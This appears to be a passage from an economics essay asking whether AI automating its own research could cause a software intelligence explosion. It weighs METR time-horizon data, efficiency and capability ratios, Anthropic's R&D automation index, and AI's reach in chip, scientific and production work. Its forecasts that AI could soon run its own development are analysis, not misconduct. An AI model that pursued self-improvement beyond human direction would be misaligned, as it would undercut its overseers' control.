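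This account fits the record, but nobody seems to have measured the weight of computers in chip research directly. If it was above 20%, either the returns to chip research are lower than 5 or the explosion condition leaves out something important, such as the time needed to build new factories. Each possibility would make explosive growth from AI less likely than the condition suggests.

### Will AI spread faster?

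People who expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies often point out that software can be copied almost instantly and reaches users through computers and networks they already have. Manufacturers had to build millions of tractors, and factories had to wait for cheap electricity and for their old buildings and machinery to wear out. A firm adopting AI usually has no building to scrap. The long delay in small towns may not recur either, because an AI company can develop a system once and sell it to small firms as easily as to large ones.

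But copied software still needs computers to run on, and equipment was only part of what slowed earlier automation. AT&T could make as many switches as it wanted and still took decades. Its experience supports the opposing view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety requirements, regulation and the pace of organisational change will spread AI's effects over decades.

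The need for organisational change is the best-supported explanation for the delays in these histories. It delayed the benefits of factory motors and office computers, and it made automatic exchanges much harder to introduce. Tractors are the exception. Hybrid corn shows that a technology can spread within a few years when it fits existing methods. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a similar split in AI, where firms quickly adopted systems for detecting financial fraud or recommending products but have been slower in complex work such as drug discovery.

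The evidence on regulation is mixed. AT&T needed approval to change its prices and had to defend the loss of operators' jobs before Congress, but its regulators also allowed it to charge customers more to cover the cost of dial equipment. In electricity, a move from local to state regulation helped utilities build the large networks that lowered prices. The effect of safety concerns is harder to test with these cases. Electric motors reduced the risk of fire, and many factories paid lower insurance premiums after installing them. AT&T waited until automatic switches were reliable, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's point, though a misdirected call does much less harm than a medical misdiagnosis.

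Low wages made farmers reluctant to replace labour with tractors in the early 1930s. AI might itself lower wages in the work it competes with, which would keep people competitive for longer, though neither side emphasises this. The effect would matter little if AI also became cheaper very quickly. If the cost of running a given AI system fell by two-thirds a year, it would halve in about eight months, enough to offset a halving of wages.

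Earlier automation waves offer no real precedent for the claim that AI can help with its own installation. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train staff and suggest new procedures, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory and a telephone switch could not teach anyone to dial. Computers did some of this, but only after people had written the programs. AI might therefore have worked out AT&T's numbering system sooner, and it could have written new billing software, but it could not have made regulators approve new prices or customers accept them.

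AI might also need less reorganisation. In the two-part billing example, partial automation failed because machines and people did not fit together well. Jones describes how AI agents might act as "virtual remote workers". An agent that reads the same emails and uses the same programs as the person it replaces would fit into existing work almost as well as a new employee. If automating only the switching lowered the saving from a good fit from 0.15 to 0.10, rather than to zero, the cost would fall from 0.85 to 0.80, and firms could profitably automate one task at a time. The early gains might be small, as they were for factories that kept their shafts, but firms could start without changing everything first.

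The obstacles also differ between AI research and the rest of the economy. Tractors had to spread across millions of farms, while a handful of companies do most research on frontier AI. Their work is already digital, they are young enough to have few settled procedures, and they know the technology better than any other users. Software research could therefore be automated much faster than these histories suggest. Chip research looks more like the AT&T case, because a change in one step has to fit with factories, suppliers and equipment designed around the existing methods. This matters for the explosion condition because chips provide most of the feedback in it.

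## Capability tests: is AI research being automated fast enough?

Capability tests measure what a model can do before firms have reorganised around it, so they can reveal a change in the pace of automation earlier than any record of use. Many consist of programming and machine-learning tasks, so they are most informative about AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli uses such tests to estimate whether machines are taking over AI research fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, with hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed.

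### Why an explosion needs both more automation and more AI labour

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and σ is 0.5. Its chips can run enough copies of an AI model to do the work of another 9,000 researchers, but only on tasks the model can do. The table gives the laboratory's research capacity as the number of researchers it would need to do the same amount of research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | AI labour worth 90,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
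|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 52,600 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 10 million |

In the first row, ten times as much AI labour raises capacity by only 10%, because people can't keep up with their half of the tasks. In the first column, a model that can do 99% of the tasks achieves no more than one that can do 90%. The same chips have to cover more tasks, and capacity can't exceed the combined work of the 1,000 people and the 9,000 AI researchers.

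A growing company can move right in the table by buying more chips. With hardware fixed, a laboratory can move right only through better software that gets more work out of each chip. Software must also make new tasks possible, which moves the laboratory down the table.

Because ideas get harder to find, both movements must be fast enough to pay for the next round of research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, AI labour has to more than double, and so does the ceiling in the last column. Tadepalli turns these requirements into two ratios that must both exceed 1:

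efficiency ratio = growth of AI work per unit of computing ÷ growth of research effort

capability ratio = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

The efficiency ratio is the returns to software research, r_S, applied to running models instead of training them. The capability ratio resembles the speed condition for essential tasks, with research effort in place of AI labour. In the long run, the lower of the two ratios determines whether progress accelerates. People's share of research tasks keeps shrinking but stays above zero as long as software is finite, so the model doesn't assume that AI ever does all the research.

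### From test scores to automated work

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead infers how fast people's share of the tasks is shrinking from the *time horizon* of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time.

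METR pays people with relevant experience to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and bases each task's length on how long the successful attempts took. If nobody succeeds, it uses an expert's estimate. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

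Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on its current set of 228 tasks, compared with 165 days on the older set.

How much work is automated each time a model's horizon doubles depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. In Tadepalli's sample of METR tasks, 74% of the human hours are in tasks longer than four hours. He assumes that beyond four hours the distribution has a *Pareto tail*, meaning that each time the task length doubles, the same fraction of the hours is in tasks longer than that. He estimates the tail's steepness at 1.31, which makes the fraction 2^(−1.31), or 40%. On this assumption,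 each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

The rest is multiplication. The rates below are in log points, a continuous measure on which 0.69 is one doubling a year.

| Step | Log points a year | Equivalent yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon grows | 1.93 | 6.9-fold rise |
| Part of that growth due to better software (46%) | 0.89 | 2.4-fold rise |
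| People's share of tasks shrinks (0.89 × 1.31) | 1.16 | 69% fall |
| Research effort grows | 0.86 | 2.4-fold rise |
| Shrinkage needed (0.86 × 0.39) | 0.34 | 28% fall |

The second row is there because a software intelligence explosion has to happen without the other 54%, which came from growth in the computing used for training. The 0.39 in the last row is 1 − σ, where σ is 0.61. People's share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as the capability condition requires, and each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling on research capacity about 11-fold.

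Efficiency has almost no margin. The pooled estimate of software progress, 0.92 log points a year, gives a ratio of 1.07.

On these numbers, AI research would also pass the harder test of keeping up with tenfold yearly growth in AI labour. If σ is 0.3, this requires the number of human tasks per AI task to fall by 80% a year. When hardware grows too, all of the horizon's growth counts, and people's share of research tasks would fall by 92% a year. Historically, all machines in American business together reduced people's share of tasks by 1.7% a year.

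### How firm the two ratios are

Tadepalli reran the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing the six inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions hold | | | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the literature, and the data come from past AI development, in which people did most of the research.

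He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it is the lower ratio in 80% of draws. Its measurement is also less certain, with his four sources putting efficiency growth anywhere from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

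The capability ratio is less certain than the simulation suggests. The typical draw gives 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges include many lower values of σ and flatter tails. There is no direct estimate of σ between AI and human researchers, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. With the other inputs at baseline, the ratio is 1.9 if σ is 0.3 and 1.35 if σ is zero, so a low σ alone doesn't make the condition fail.

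The tail matters more when σ is low, and only 15 tasks determine its baseline steepness. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work rather than 60%. The ratio is then 1.4 if σ is 0.61 and 0.8 if σ is 0.3. The true tail may be flatter still, because some research problems take months but the longest task with a measured human time takes 18.5 hours, which makes long work look rarer than it is.

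### Completing a test task and automating research

The same formula can estimate how much research is left for people at a given moment, which provides a rough check on the formula. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026, including the much shorter ones at which models succeed 80% of the time. The last column applies Tadepalli's tail to the 50% horizon.

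| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Research left to people, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 18% |

It is hard to believe that people's share of AI research fell from 57% to 18% in three months. If the standard were the 80% horizon, people's share would have been more than 74% in all three cases.

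Succeeding half the time is a low standard for handing over work. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a researcher 12 hours. The researcher needs two hours to check the result, and half the time has to do the task from scratch. The average human time is 2 + 6 = 8 hours, so the agent saves a third of the researcher's time. If checking took six hours, the agent would save no time.

Tadepalli reasonably replies that his condition depends only on how fast the horizon grows. If real research required a test horizon ten times as long, people's share would start higher but shrink at the same rate. METR originally found the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success. The baseline also leaves a lot of room for error, since the capability condition would hold even if the horizon doubled only every 15 months.

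METR's 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but its 80% horizon rose only 1.4-fold. The difference may be chance, as the 95% interval for the newer model's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. But real research shows signs of the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through those figures puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below METR's, though they double about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If laboratories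 hand over only work that agents do reliably, Tadepalli's formula should use the slower 80% series.

METR's measurements have also become less precise as models have improved. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, because the tests contain too few tasks that the best models fail. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed that the results are "extremely noisy".

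METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times that METR treats as exact. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

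However, each doubling of the horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made early progress look too fast, but it doesn't explain the recent pace. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, when the steps were harder. The later doublings were quicker even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours.

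More seriously, task length may be the wrong measure of difficulty for some research. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and they have clear goals and need little outside context. The average task has about three of the 16 features METR uses to rate how closely tasks resemble messy real work. Companies can also train models most easily on work that a computer can check.

METR addressed this question in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations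 useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If AI's judgement improves slowly, people's share of research stops shrinking once AI has taken over everything else. Suppose 20% of research work depends on judgement. Unlimited AI labour could then raise research capacity at most 62-fold at Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, or tenfold at a σ of 0.3, because people would still have to do that 20%. The result would be a very large speed-up without an explosion.

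### Improvements within an agent's reach

Tadepalli describes the state of software with a single number, so a superficial improvement counts as much as a deep one if both save the same amount of computing. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) think this measure misses how AI agents contribute when they work on their own. They compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People search the whole tree slowly, while agents search faster but only up to a certain height.

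In a simple example, a tree has 100 apples, and agents can reach 60 of them. For each unit spent on them, agents find half of the remaining apples they can reach. People find a quarter of all the remaining apples for each unit spent on them.

| Units spent | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 55 | 56 |
| 3 | 48 | 42 |
| 4 | 44 | 32 |
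| 6 | 41 | 18 |

Agents are ahead at first, but people overtake them after a little more than two units. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that a time horizon loosely measures this crossing point. They estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve an already well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent again would not produce the same gain, because it would search among the same easy improvements.

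In the example, a company does best to spend about one unit on agents and the rest on people. People then pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per unit as before, but from a better starting point. Each new model therefore brings a jump in progress instead of a permanently faster rate, and the next jump requires a model that can reach higher. The jumps can sustain themselves if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. This depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

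A public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, as quickly as possible gives some idea of the difference between hard improvements ("high apples") and easy ones ("low apples"). Over 77 records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. AI systems helped to set only a few of the records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9% through standard programming techniques. In another experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found 20 that worked, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy had missed all 20 but considered none groundbreaking.

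These examples date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models can presumably do better. The examples are also consistent with fast overall progress, because laboratories release models often and each human discovery gives agents new improvements to find.

Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents are plentiful, so their model can't show whether a shortage of AI labour, the tighter constraint in Tadepalli's estimates, would slow progress. But it suggests that Tadepalli's efficiency ratio may be too high for AI researchers. The ratio mostly measures the work of people, and AI researchers would run out of improvements sooner. Even a small drop from 1.07 would make the condition fail.

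### Computing for experiments

Automated researchers also need computing power to train models that test their ideas. Tadepalli counts only the computing power used to run the researchers. In a laboratory with fixed hardware, chips that run researchers are unavailable for experiments, so adding more automated researchers could leave each one with less computing power for experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily research labour can substitute for this computing, and their two estimates support opposite conclusions. Tadepalli reports an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they count all research computing, which means that labour substitutes easily. When they count experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful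 only in fixed proportions.

The difference matters greatly for a software intelligence explosion. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important to a laboratory's research, and AI then multiplies research labour by a thousand while computing stays the same. The laboratory does 330 times as much research if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but no more than before if it is zero.

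Which estimate applies probably depends on whether a result from a small model also holds for a large one. If it does, researchers can replace one large experiment with many small ones and careful thought. Cunningham and Shetty expect this to vary within AI research. Testing a new way to prompt a model or connect it to tools takes little computing power, but finding out whether a change to a model's initial training works at full scale is slow and takes a lot. Agents might therefore run out of improvements of the first kind while progress on the second is still limited by computing power.

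Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the constraint would slow progress without necessarily preventing an explosion, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. This is plausible, since past improvements did the same. But an explosion would then depend even more on efficiency gains, which would have to provide both the AI researchers and their experiments.

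Counting the computing used for experiments as part of research effort lowers both ratios, as it did r_S. In a variant that Tadepalli uses as the upper end of his range, experiments make up two-thirds of research spending, and effort grows by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. With his other baseline values unchanged, the capability ratio falls to 2.6, still well above 1, but the efficiency ratio falls to 0.8, which rules out an explosion.

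The most direct evidence on these constraints comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no sign that computing, algorithms or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

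If AI already accounts for that much of the acceleration, future estimates of both ratios will have to count AI's work as research effort, which will lower the ratios unless progress speeds up to match. METR's result also comes from a company whose computing power was still growing, so it is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the process could sustain itself on fixed hardware.

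## Records of AI use: how far automation has reached in each sector

The explosion condition depends on the fraction of workers' former tasks that AI now does in software research, chip research, general research and production. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction task by task in any of the four. Epoch AI has proposed a standard task list for AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, but cautions that a list alone would not be enough to forecast automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies currently each report different statistics about their research, with no agreed standard. Outside those companies, most records show only who uses AI.

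### Software research: Anthropic's index

Anthropic has published the most systematic figures. Its R&D Automation Index divides the company's AI research and development into 378 task categories and rates how far Claude, its AI model, has automated each one. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026.

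| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI alone, from finding the problem to deploying the solution | none |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close direction | about 65% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People do most or all of it | under 10% |

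AI has automated none of this research, a quarter of it or more than nine-tenths, depending on which categories count as automated. The f in the theory is a share of individual steps, and each of these categories includes both steps that Claude does and steps that people do. If Claude does 90% of the steps in work it leads and 50% in work on which it collaborates, its share of all the steps, f_S, is about 55%. If the proportions are 70% and 20%, f_S is about 31%. Anthropic has not published anything that would show which estimate is closer.

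The share of work that Claude leads was below 1% in February. If that share were f_S, the number of human tasks per AI task would have fallen by about 97% in six months, while even the most demanding version of the speed condition requires only an 80% fall in a year. But the index jumps when a category crosses a threshold. If Claude's share of the steps in a typical category rose from 60% to 75%, and the threshold for "leads" were 70%, the index would go from zero to 100% while the number of human steps per AI step only halved. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents, and it calls the index a prototype.

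### More code and busier researchers

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what an eightfold rise in code output could mean for research as a whole. Suppose an engineer spends half her time on code and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time at all, she could finish at most twice as many projects and write twice as much code. By the same logic, an eightfold rise means either that other work originally took up no more than an eighth of her time, or that AI sped up the other work too. Another explanation,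 offered in a reply to Kwa, is that engineers use the extra code to try many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since Anthropic had chosen not to spend that time on them.

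In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees at Anthropic was that the company's best model let them produce about four times as much as without AI. By October, staff using the newest internal model put the figure at about twelve times in informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and because an individual's speed differs from the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, citing its own research showing that people answer such questions badly.

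Even accurate answers would overstate the effect on research, because researchers are only one input to it. Epoch estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing makes up the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 1, making every researcher twelve times as productive raises research effort 2.3-fold, and making them four times as productive raises it 1.6-fold.

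### Which parts of AI research remain human

The same company records show a clear division between carrying out research and choosing what to research. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Agents do best on this kind of work, where the goal and the test of success are fixed in advance.

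Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then decided whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, but the improvement over five months is still informative.

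In a more ambitious experiment, a team of AI agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

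In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. They asked the papers' authors to judge the results instead of using a fixed score. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, though they fit Anthropic's own account, in which people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends.

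OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene. On Anthropic's scale, the intern would probably fall between AL3 and AL4.

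### Has AI research sped up?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic rose during the autumn. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top scores on the tests it relied on. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the card's estimate at 1.5-fold or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7-fold.

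METR's independent study in November gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is higher than the Haiku card's figure because it includes models that Anthropic has trained but not released. Anthropic's August statement compares research with and without AI, whereas METR compares progress since October 2025 with earlier progress, when AI was already helping somewhat.

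METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. It is less sure how large the acceleration was, because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed on how to read the data. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but does accept free use of their models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the company's removal of evidence from the published report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to say by how much.

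A doubling within a year is large by any historical standard. Thezvi concludes from a naive extrapolation that AI could be running its own development in less than a year, though Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing over the same period.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to answer that question with existing data. It follows one round of the software loop: research improves software, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

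returns to research × gain in capability from better software × gain in research effort from capability > 1

Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They set the returns to research, r_S, to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They estimate the second factor by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing used to train them, assuming that better software helps as much as more computing. On that assumption, tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score.

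With returns of 1, research effort must triple each time software efficiency triples, or progress slows. So a gain of 7 capability points must triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research roughly 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on the last factor, so the calculation uses staff surveys instead. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise over those 16 points.

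The paper concludes that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was strengthening. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and researchers are only part of research effort, so the true gain per point may have been well below 9%. On the other hand, the result is very sensitive to r_S:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r_S, if effort triples each year | Gain needed per ECI point |
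|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% would already be enough.

An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling meets the 15% condition if the newer model scores no more than four or five points higher. The difference between the two models' scores is not public, and the polls are poor evidence, but this is the comparison to watch. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

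The acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model needs two processes that each account for half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and his co-authors call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also allow for a lasting but narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes far better at optimising algorithms and other checkable work but little better at the tasks that make up most of the economy. In that case f_S could rise towards 100% while f in production hardly rose.

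### Chip research

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known use of AI in chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained it to arrange the large blocks on a chip. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months.

Other researchers disputed this. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did as well or better. Google's team replied that the rebuilt version had not first been trained on other chips and had used far less computing power. Google kept using AlphaChip and said in 2024 that the system had placed 25 blocks on its latest AI chip with 6.2% less wiring than engineers' layouts. Both sides may be right, since a tool can save time for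 a company that has trained it heavily and still be little better than the alternatives.

Layout is also a small part of chip research. Before layout, engineers decide what the chip should do, describe the circuits in code and check that the description is correct. Language models can help with much of that work. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, and engineers checked the change before adopting it. Conventional design software counts towards the share of tasks done by machines of all kinds, but not towards the share done by AI.

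Much of the past progress came from smaller transistors, which depend on new materials, machines and factory processes. To test a process change, a manufacturer has to send silicon wafers through hundreds of steps over weeks or months. AI can suggest a better experiment, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to process the wafers.

No chip company publishes anything like Anthropic's index, so any figure for f_H is a guess. If design makes up half of the human work in chip research and AI does a fifth of that design work, f_H is 10%. If AI has taken over little more than some layout and code, f_H may be 1%. This difference matters more than it would in any other sector, because chip research has a weight of 5 in the explosion condition.

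### General research

In the rest of science, AI has made the most progress on prediction and analysis. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in half a century. Models have also become good at repeating computational work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its data and code. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

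Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, roughly the historical average. The sample was small, especially in the second phase, but the results suggest that AI helps more with designing molecules that the body tolerates than with picking the right disease mechanism.

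Trials are also hard to shorten with better software, which makes them a bottleneck of the kind Benjamin Jones describes. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI does the laboratory work instantly, the total falls from ten years to six. Laboratories could then send many more candidates into trials, but testing them would require more patients, doctors and money.

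Evidence from working scientists is limited. The most widely quoted field study, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), reported that an AI tool helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the work was done, said it had no confidence in the data. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that research involving AI covers a narrower range of topics. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in output doesn't show how much AI helps.

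These records suggest that AI does a substantial share of the analysis in some fields, but almost none of the laboratory work, fieldwork or clinical testing in most fields. An f_A between 2% and 10% seems reasonable. Even 10% would add only 0.05 to the explosion condition, so the uncertainty has little effect on that condition.

### Production: adoption, use and output

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22%. The number of non-users per user fell from 4.6 to 3.5, or by about 31% a year. If that pace continued, AI would take about twelve years to spread from 10% to 90% of firms, about as long as hybrid corn took where it spread most slowly.

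A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for a letter or AI runs its customer service, so working hours are a better measure of how far automation has reached. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from an August 2025 survey that American workers spent 5.7% of their hours using generative AI and that it saved them 1.6% of all hours. The time saved is closer to f_Y, because a worker who uses AI for an hour is still working during that hour. Use has grown since then, and these figures exclude other kinds of AI, so 1% to 5% is a reasonable range for f_Y in late 2026.

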